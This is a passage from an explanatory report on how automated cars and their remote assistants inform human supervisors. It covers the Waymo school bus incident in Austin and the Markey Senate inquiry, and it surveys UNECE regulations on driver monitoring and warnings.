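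Delay on the data link seems a less likely explanation. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres, so sending the video and returning the answer would normally add about a third of a second in total. The bus was still loading when the car drove past, so a picture a fraction of a second old would have shown much the same scene. An unusually bad connection could have frozen the video for longer, but there is no evidence of one.

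The senator's office also asks whether the agent held an American driving licence. Waymo requires all its agents to have a driving licence, and those without an American one work in the Philippines, so an agent in Michigan probably had an American licence. The NTSB hasn't confirmed whether this agent did.

The wording of the question is more suspect. It covers both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, so a "No" could mean that the vehicle was another kind of bus, that it was a school bus with its lights off, or perhaps that the agent couldn't see any lights. The software would have needed to treat these differently. "Active signals" is also vague, because a bus has indicators and brake lights too. A safer question would be "Are the red lights flashing or the stop arms out?", with a "can't tell" option that keeps the car stopped. The NTSB has confirmed the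 wording but has not established that it confused the agent.

The other traffic could also have misled the agent. Four cars had driven past the bus by the time the reply came. An agent who saw them, either live or by rewinding the video, might reasonably have inferred that the bus wasn't signalling, but this would have been weak evidence because drivers often pass school buses illegally. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* (2026) cites a survey that estimated about 39.3 million violations in the previous year.

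Published figures aren't enough to judge whether the agent was overworked, because Waymo hasn't disclosed how often its cars need an answer from an agent. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars that drove over four million miles a week, or roughly 340 miles per agent in an average hour. If cars needed an answer every 100 miles, each agent would get three or four requests an hour. If they needed one every five miles, each agent would get more than one request a minute and have little time to rewind anything.

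### Arriving in the middle of the scene

An agent, like a Level 3 driver who looks up from an email, has to build situation awareness of a scene they haven't been following. In Endsley's terms, the agent in Michigan had to perceive the lights and stop arms, comprehend that the bus was loading students, and anticipate that a child might cross in front of the car. A driver approaching the bus would normally have seen it slow down and start signalling. The agent could see this only by rewinding, which takes time and has to seem worth doing.

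The agent had much more time than the Level 3 driver because the car was already stationary. The car did not need a reply within ten seconds and could have waited until the bus moved off. Response speed is therefore a poor measure of good remote assistance in a case like this.

Research on delay mostly applies to remote driving rather than remote assistance. The senator's report cites a 2019 study by Neumeier and colleagues as suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. This makes sense because someone steering a moving car remotely is always reacting to where it was a moment ago. The same delay doesn't necessarily endanger a parked car waiting for advice, and the report acknowledges that no research has identified how much delay makes remote assistance dangerous.

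Politicians have also focused on distance. Representative Buddy Carter (2026) urged the Department of Transportation to investigate remote staff based abroad, and listed situational awareness among his concerns. But the wrong answer in Austin came from Michigan, where school buses use much the same lights and stop arms as in Texas. Agents in the Philippines may still be less familiar with American school buses, which would be a legitimate worry.

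The agent's understanding of how the car works matters as well as their view of the road. Waymo says publicly that its software doesn't rely solely on what agents tell it. An agent who has absorbed this may assume that the car will catch a mistaken "No", while the software may be relying on the agent's answer. There is no evidence that the Austin agent thought this way, but a company could guard against it by showing agents what the car will do next, such as "If you answer No, the car will pass the bus".

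### How much one answer should count

The software had stopped for the bus, so it had some evidence that the bus was signalling. A remote assistant then told it that the bus was not. How much this answer should have changed the software's estimate depends on how often remote assistants are wrong, and can be calculated with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability given new evidence.

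Suppose the software estimates a 90% probability that the signals are on, and agents err equally often whether the signals are on or off. All the numbers here are invented. In 1,000 such stops, the signals would be on in 900 and off in 100.

| | Agents err 1% of the time | Agents err 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Signals active, agent wrongly answers "No" | 9 of 900 | 90 of 900 |
| Signals off, agent rightly answers "No" | 99 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
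| Chance that the signals are active after a "No" | 9 of 108, or 8% | 90 of 180, or 50% |

If *e* is the agents' error rate, the probability that the true answer is "yes" after an agent says "No" is 0.9*e* ÷ (0.9*e* + 0.1(1 − *e*)). If agents rarely err, their "No" turns the software's confident "yes" into a fairly confident "no". If they err one time in ten, the probability is 50%, because they are wrong as often as the software is.

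Even an 8% chance that the signals are active may be too high to justify driving on. If a company considers passing a loading bus 100 times worse than waiting unnecessarily, the car should go only when that chance is below about 1%. A second "No" from another agent who also errs 1% of the time would lower the probability from 8% to about 0.1%. If both agents erred 10% of the time, the probability would still be 10% after the second "No".

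These calculations assume that the agents' mistakes are unrelated to each other and to the software's, which is doubtful because they all depend on the same cameras. If glare hides the lights from the software, it may also hide them from both agents, and then two matching answers are little better evidence than one. An agent's error rate on easy questions is also a poor predictor of its error rate on hard ones. A pool of agents could be right 99% of the time overall because most requests are simple, yet be wrong about school buses one time in ten.

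Waymo's software may not combine evidence this way. The company says only that the software evaluates a remote assistant's answer and decides whether to use it. But any method of deciding has to give the answer some weight, and that weight is a guess unless the error rate for that type of question is known.

No company appears to publish such a rate. The letters to Markey from Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro and Tesla don't include one, and his office's report gives none for Waymo or Zoox. Some companies could probably calculate one because they already review their operators' work. Tesla's team leaders audit a random selection of help requests to check whether the operator took the right action. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, searches a database of its agents' interactions for ones they could have handled better, and its managers watch agents at work to assess their accuracy.

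### What companies told the Senate inquiry

Markey wrote to the seven companies on 3 February 2026. Waymo revealed at a Senate hearing that month that some of its remote staff work in the Philippines. Markey's letter contained 14 questions, covering matters such as how often remote staff help, where they work, what licences they hold and how long the data takes to travel. His office published its findings on 31 March. The companies were fairly open about where their staff worked and much less so about delay:

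| Company | Where remote staff work | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 ms within the United States, 250 ms from abroad |
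| Zoox | Not overseas | 333 ms at worst |

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff help. May Mobility treated the figure as confidential business information and argued that it could mislead, because companies don't measure it in a standard way. Motional disclosed only that the share of requests concerning unusual stationary obstacles had fallen from about 90% in 2022 to about 6% now. This suggests that its cars handle such obstacles better, but the total number of requests could have risen or fallen.

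Waymo argued that the raw number of requests isn't "material to understanding the performance" of its system. It said that the vast majority are resolved before an agent answers, and that the number per mile has fallen as the software has improved. This is a fair objection to publishing only the total. A car that requests help at every dark traffic light might be safer than one that drives through without asking, but its total would look worse.

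But Waymo could meet that objection by leaving out the requests that resolve themselves and reporting how often an answer changed what the car did, and how often such an answer was wrong. Readers would learn far more about a case like the one in Austin from those two figures than from the location of the staff, which got most of the attention.

Markey's office goes further, concluding that frequent help undermines the companies' claims of autonomy. Frequent help would show that a fleet depends on people, but not that its cars are unsafe, just as talking often to air traffic control doesn't show that a pilot is bad. Markey is also campaigning to regulate remote staff, so his report reads as an argument for regulation.

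The inquiry asked for details of any crash or near miss in which remote assistance had played a part. Motional said it had had none. Aurora repeated that its specialists only give advice, and May Mobility pointed to the crash reports that NHTSA already collects. In these replies, the companies treat the question as settled because the car has final control, even though the Austin agent also only gave advice.

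### When hundreds of cars ask at once

About three weeks before the school bus incident, Waymo's remote assistance had failed in the opposite way. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask an agent to confirm that it is safe and appropriate to proceed, and wait for the reply.

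In a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) described what followed. Some traffic signals had gone dark by noon, and the cars managed without notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests to remote agents rose well above normal, and the agents took longer to reply. Some cars waited for an answer at junctions with dark signals, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its ride service and worked to park its cars or bring them back.

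A queue like this can form suddenly. Suppose 70 agents take 20 seconds over each request, and so can answer 210 a minute. At 180 requests a minute, hardly anyone waits. If requests rise by a third to 240, the queue grows by 30 cars a minute, and after ten minutes a new request waits almost a minute and a half. These numbers are invented, and the real limit would be lower because agents can answer only the types of request they are certified for. A blackout also makes requests arrive together, so staffing for an average day is bound to fall short.

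Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Waymo points out that this count includes stops in ordinary traffic jams, not just at dark signals, and that over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. The company knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved by hand. School Bus Fleet, however, reports that hundreds of robotaxis stalled at junctions and blocked emergency vehicles.

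Waymo maintains that its software can confidently recognise a dark signal in most contexts. If so, many of these cars were waiting for approval to do something they could already do. Requesting confirmation seems prudent for one car, but it becomes a hazard when hundreds do it within the same hour. An agent facing a long queue may also answer more hastily, which would raise the error rate. Waymo's filing doesn't address that possibility.

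Since the power cut, Waymo has added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals, and a way to mark a whole area as blacked out so that cars there need to send fewer requests. Marking an area is sensible because one human judgment can replace hundreds of identical ones. But a mistake would affect every car in the area, so marking it needs more care than answering a single request.

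Some delays happen because a remote assistant can't resolve an emergency quickly enough. After a mass shooting in Austin, a police officer had to leave the scene to move a stalled Waymo. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) cites this as evidence that remote supervision has limits when a car or the public needs urgent help.

### The recall and what came after it

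The January incident was one of many involving Waymos and school buses. Austin's school district documented 19 violations in the 2025–26 school year, including one in which a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Atlanta's public schools recorded six. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2025. On 10 December, Waymo notified the agency of a recall of 3,067 cars, carried out through a software update. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), Waymo said it had finished installing the update in November.

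Waymo attributed the earlier violations partly to a software fault that let cars proceed after slowing or stopping for a bus. In the January case, the car also stopped and then proceeded, but a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer in between. It isn't known how many of the other violations involved a remote assistant. If several did, fixing how the software recognises a bus would solve only part of the problem, because a car that detects the bus correctly can still act on an assistant's wrong answer.

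The district had asked Waymo to stay away from its schools at pick-up and drop-off times until the cars obeyed the law, and Waymo refused. Koopman thinks the company could also have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking apps to avoid the buses. Either measure would have reduced the need to ask an agent about buses.

In November 2026, NHTSA began a query covering 2,895 cars to examine whether the recall had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) quotes the agency as finding that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy. Waymo replied that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, though violations are cited only if someone catches them. Austin's figures are unusually complete because its buses carry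 enforcement cameras, whereas reports from Atlanta relied on witnesses. The query was still open on 20 November, when The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reported two further recalls, one concerning how the cars respond to officers directing traffic.

Waymo's overall record is much better than these incidents suggest. Waymo calculates that over their first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas. Those crashes matter more than traffic violations, and nobody was hurt in the January incident. But school bus violations are so rare relative to a robotaxi's total mileage, and so rarely involve a crash, that a serious weakness around school buses could barely affect the overall figure.

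Waymo's record around school buses is harder to compare with that of human drivers. Koopman's "back-of-the-envelope" estimate is that Waymo's is perhaps ten times worse, but he doesn't show the calculation. On East Oltorf Street, five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them while the Waymo was stopped. A proper comparison would need the number of times Waymos and human drivers met a loading bus, and how often each failed to wait.

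## Rules on what a car must tell its driver

Tesla, Uber and Waymo largely decided for themselves what to show the people who depended on their cars, but regulators in much of the world now make some of those decisions. The most detailed rules come from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle forum writes technical regulations that countries inside and outside Europe apply. In those countries, a government authority has to approve a new model before it goes on sale, so the authority can demand a better warning before anyone has crashed.

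### What a Level 2 car has to show

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers Level 2 systems. It requires the car to inform or warn the driver about:

- whether the system is active or on stand-by
- a manoeuvre in progress
- a manoeuvre the car intends to make or wants her to confirm
- anything she needs to do, such as take control
- a limit of the system's design that the car has reached
- a limit it has detected ahead
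- a failure it has detected

The first item addresses a problem from Mueller and colleagues' survey, in which many owners didn't know when their own steering would switch off lane centering. But the manufacturer can choose a visual, audible or vibrating signal to suit the circumstances, so a small icon might be enough, which the driver would have to notice.

The list doesn't include the car's reasons for what it does. A car might brake on an empty motorway because its software has mistaken a sign for an obstacle. Braking in a straight line isn't a manoeuvre under UNECE's definition, which requires a change of path that takes the car at least partly out of its lane. The software hasn't detected a failure or a limit either, because it is responding normally to what it has classified as an obstacle. The car could show "active" throughout and still give the driver everything on the list. A vaguer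 clause calls for messages that encourage drivers to understand what the system is about to do, but it doesn't cover the reasons.

A similar gap exists when the driver presses the accelerator. UNECE allows the system to stay in active mode during this override, and the list doesn't expressly require a message telling the driver that the car will not brake. George McGee's Tesla displayed such a message before the Key Largo crash, but he may have missed it.

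A car can only warn about limits it detects. Manufacturers must tell the authority which limits the system can't detect and justify why it is safe anyway. The system must also be able to detect failures such as a blocked sensor. NHTSA doubts that Tesla's cameras can do something similar in glare and fog. Rules about what a car displays can't make up for a failure to detect the problem.

### Making sure the driver is looking

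To get drivers to notice what happens on the road, UNECE requires the car to monitor them. It must track where the driver is looking and whether her hands are on the wheel. Above 10 km/h, the original 2024 text sets these latest times for each step, counted from when she looks away or lets go:

| Step | Eyes off the road | Hands off the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| First request | 5 s | 5 s, or 10 s if her eyes are on the road |
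| Stronger request | 8 s | 15 s, or 20 s |
| Alert to take control | 13 s | No separate deadline |
| Car begins to bring itself to a safe stop | 18 s | 25 s, or 30 s |

These are long times on a motorway. At 130 km/h, the car covers 180 metres before it must first ask the driver to look at the road, and 650 metres before it must begin to stop. Still, the Uber operator once looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break, and a car on this schedule would have begun to stop before she looked up.

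Drivers who repeatedly look away and glance back are harder to regulate. Under UNECE Regulation 171, a driver can count as attentive again after looking at the road for as little as 200 milliseconds. Manufacturers must have a strategy for repeated short glances away, but the regulation doesn't specify how many are too many. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) shows the risk in its investigation of two 2024 crashes, in which Fords using BlueCruise, a hands-free Level 2 system, hit stationary vehicles and killed three people. Ford's monitoring reset its distraction timer whenever the driver glanced briefly at the road. It also couldn't distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it. Regulation 171 excludes the dashboard from the areas that count as watching the road, but it has no explicit test for a phone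 in the driver's line of sight.

UNECE also acknowledges that current systems can't directly detect a driver whose eyes are on the road but whose mind is elsewhere.

Regulation 171's penalty for persistent inattention is stricter than McGee's strikeouts, which he could clear by shifting into Park and back. The manufacturer must disable the system until the next start if the driver's prolonged inattention has made the car begin an emergency stop more than once. But the threshold is high, and a driver who responds to the warnings just in time might never reach it.

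UNECE's forum has since adopted separate regulations on warnings for tired and distracted drivers. The distraction regulation passed by 35 votes to none, according to *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The site's *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System* (2026) records the same margin for the drowsiness regulation.

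### What manufacturers must tell buyers

Besides the manual, Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to provide free information in plain language, for example in a video or on a website. This information must cover the driver's responsibilities, what the system can and can't do, how it monitors her, what each message means, and how the car behaves when the system reaches a limit.

McGee never read his manual, and he might not have watched a free video either. UNECE acknowledges in its introduction to the regulation that neither the rules nor the approval authority can guarantee that drivers review and understand the material.

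Manufacturers also mustn't describe the system in a way that would mislead customers about its abilities, limits or level of automation. This ban applies to documentation and educational material for consumers, so it may not cover a chief executive's social media post, such as Elon Musk's reply about texting. UNECE is weaker on names, saying only in the introduction that manufacturers "should" avoid marketing terms that national authorities have deemed misleading.

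Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes it a criminal offence for a business to promote a vehicle in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself safely and legally. The Act also lets ministers reserve certain words for vehicles the government has authorised as self-driving. The government consulted on the reserved words in 2025 and planned to have the whole Act in operation in the second half of 2027.

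The British test is unusual because it depends on what the audience is likely to believe, so a company couldn't defend a misleading slogan just by citing accurate small print. Surveys like the American one on the names of Level 2 systems would be useful evidence. California reached a similar result under its own law when it challenged Tesla's names for its systems, but only after Tesla had used them for years.

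Information given at purchase can also go out of date. Regulation 171 therefore requires compliance with UN Regulation No 156, under which manufacturers must tell users, before a software update, what the update is for and which vehicle functions it changes. This would help the owners who had to relearn their cars after each update, if the description is more specific than "improved driving behaviour".

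### Letting the car do more

UNECE has kept expanding what Level 2 cars may do. The first major amendments became binding on 26 September 2025 (UN Treaty Collection, 2025). In January 2026, UNECE's working party on automated vehicles approved a second set and sent it to the forum for a vote in June. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* explains that the second set would let a car overtake without asking the driver first. The driver could take her hands off the wheel on motorways but would have to keep them on it on other roads, including city streets.

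The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, thinks the changes put the marketing of new features first. Its automation expert, Mütze, had already argued in *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes* for banning both functions at Level 2 until scientists agree that they are safe. The driver would be responsible for a collision during a manoeuvre she hadn't chosen.

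Some governments had doubts too. According to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), China asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway raised a similar question. The chair of the drafting group replied that the amendments were meant to add new uses, not fix safety problems, which doesn't really answer the question. Norway welcomed the better driver monitoring but worried that the changes would bring Level 2 too close to automated driving.

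Norway is partly worried about drivers' mental models. When a car steers, overtakes and lets the driver fold her arms, she has many reasons to think it is in charge, and only the warnings as evidence that it isn't. UNECE makes the same argument in its introduction, warning that drivers are likely to supervise a better system less closely. The amended text of UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 171 de las Naciones Unidas* (2025, Spanish edition) adds that the rules rest on data from a limited number of vehicles and will need continual review.

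Cars that initiate manoeuvres must also notify the driver first. The original text required at least three seconds' notice where possible. A 2025 revision instead requires enough notice for the driver to understand both the manoeuvre and the traffic, so the time depends on how complicated they are. This is a better rule in principle, since three seconds may be plenty on an empty road but too little on a busy one. However, it is harder to enforce because someone has to decide how much time drivers need.

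### Ten seconds at Level 3

At Level 3, the rules have to bring the driver's attention back to the road. UN Regulation No 157 covers automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads. It has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the UN Treaty Collection's *United Nations Regulation No. 157* (2020).

The car must make its takeover request with a visual signal and either a sound or a vibration. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must strengthen the request within four seconds. Built-in screens must stop showing films or other entertainment when the request begins, which makes the request easier to notice, but the rule can't stop entertainment on the driver's phone.

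If she still doesn't take over, the car brakes to a stop with its hazard lights on. It must normally wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting this manoeuvre, but it can start at once after a severe fault. So she doesn't have to rescue a car that has simply stopped driving itself, as she might have to at Level 2.

Ten seconds is also about what one research review considered adequate for a distracted driver, but some drivers need more time than others. The system can't give ten seconds' notice of a hazard that its sensors detect four seconds away, so it has to handle such hazards itself. The regulation also doesn't establish that a driver who takes the wheel in time has understood why the car alerted her.

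### Cars with no driver to warn

On 24 June 2026, UNECE's forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists it as No 185. The forum also adopted a parallel set of technical rules. The proposal for these rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to monitor their cars after launch and report on them.

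Manufacturers must present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. The Star's *UN adopts new driverless rules* (2026) reports that the car must drive at least as well as a competent human in the situations it was designed for, and must record safety-relevant data for the authorities. Those records are for investigators, though, and a passenger can't use them to find out why her car has stopped.

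The competent-driver standard could help with remote assistance. A competent driver wouldn't have passed the school bus in Austin, so a company could hardly satisfy the standard by arguing that its software had only followed a person's advice. But the standard concerns how the car drives, so to prevent the mistake, a company would still have to work out what the assistant needs to see and how to word the question.

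In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the regulations but described them as the start of an evolving framework. That seems right, since few authorities have any experience of judging a safety case for a driverless car.

### The American gap

American manufacturers certify their own cars, so no authority has to approve a Level 2 display before the first sale. In its March 2026 report on the BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB found that the United States also lacked federal guidelines for implementing partial automation and needed standard performance requirements for driver monitoring. It added that without federal rules on recording, investigators couldn't rely on getting data about what a Level 2 system had done before a crash.

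The NTSB can only recommend changes. In letters dated 14 April, NTSB (2026) urged NHTSA to require driver monitoring that detects repeated short glances and phones in the line of sight, and asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines. The NTSB requested replies within 90 days. It had first recommended performance standards for Level 2 driver monitoring in 2020.

NHTSA can act after cars go on sale, as it did with the Autopilot recall. This lets manufacturers introduce new features quickly, but it leaves drivers to discover the problems on public roads. A recall also fixes only one company's design, while a standard would apply to every manufacturer.

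Consumer ratings fill some of the gap. *Test & Assessment Protocol* (2020), from the European crash-testing programme Euro NCAP, was an early attempt to rate how well assisted driving systems keep drivers engaged. It considered the information given to consumers and how the car displays the system's status. Under its "balance principle", a car's score for assistance was the lower of two marks, one for how much the car helps and the other for how well it keeps the driver involved. In the first results, a Tesla Model 3 got 87 out of 100 for help but 36 for engagement, so its assistance score was 36, and making the car more capable would not have raised it.

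The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published its own ratings of Level 2 safeguards in 2024. Of 14 systems, it rated one acceptable, two marginal and eleven poor. The NTSB considers both organisations' tests stricter than anything the American government requires. Manufacturers care about ratings because they advertise good ones, but a company that expects a poor rating can still sell the car.

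### Nobody has to test whether drivers understand

The rules cover all five conditions to some extent, but authorities and testers check them in very different ways:

| Condition | Main rules | What they check |
|---|---|---|
| Available | Detecting limits and failures (Regulation 171); recording data (185) | Documents and driving tests |
| Shown | Required messages (171); takeover request (157) | The display and the documents behind it |
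| Noticed | Eyes-on and hands-on requests (171); stronger takeover request (157); distraction and drowsiness warnings | Whether the car detects an inattentive driver and warns her |
| Correctly understood | Information for buyers and ban on misleading them (171); British marketing offence; Euro NCAP's rating | Mostly the content and wording |
| Understood in time | Notice of limits and manoeuvres (171); ten-second minimum (157) | The timing of the signal |

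Regulation 171 requires messages that are "designed to actively encourage driver understanding". But UNECE explains in the introduction that it uses "shall be designed to" where performance is hard to test directly and the design is easier to assess. An engineer can therefore satisfy the clause by explaining to an official why a symbol ought to be clear. Another clause forbids messages that lead to confusion, but nothing in the body of the regulation requires the manufacturer to test whether its messages confuse ordinary drivers.

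Such tests are possible. The European rule behind the UN's drowsiness regulation already requires trials with human participants, though these test whether the car recognises a tired driver. European medicine law comes closer, because it requires companies to consult patients about the leaflet in the box, usually by asking them to find a piece of information and explain it. A tester could similarly show people a dashboard on which lane centering has gone to stand-by and ask who is steering. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety did much the same in its dashboard study, with only 80 volunteers.

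The industry accepts some regulation. CLEPA, the European suppliers' association, contributed to Regulation 171 and welcomed it. But manufacturers could reasonably object to compulsory comprehension tests because of their cost, and because a trial for every software update would be slow and might delay safety fixes. Requiring new trials only for updates that change the display or the driver's duties would avoid most of these problems.

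Alert fatigue is a stronger objection to adding warnings than to testing the existing ones. UNECE has already made one concession to it by letting drivers permanently silence the signal for a new speed limit. A comprehension test might even justify removing a message if people understood the car just as well without it.

UNECE suggests a common standard for displays and signals, so that someone who changes cars doesn't have to learn a new set. This would help people who rent or share cars, but it could lock in a mediocre design before anyone has found a better one. A comprehension test would leave manufacturers free to use any symbol, sound or sentence, as long as most drivers could correctly say what the car was doing and what they had to do themselves.
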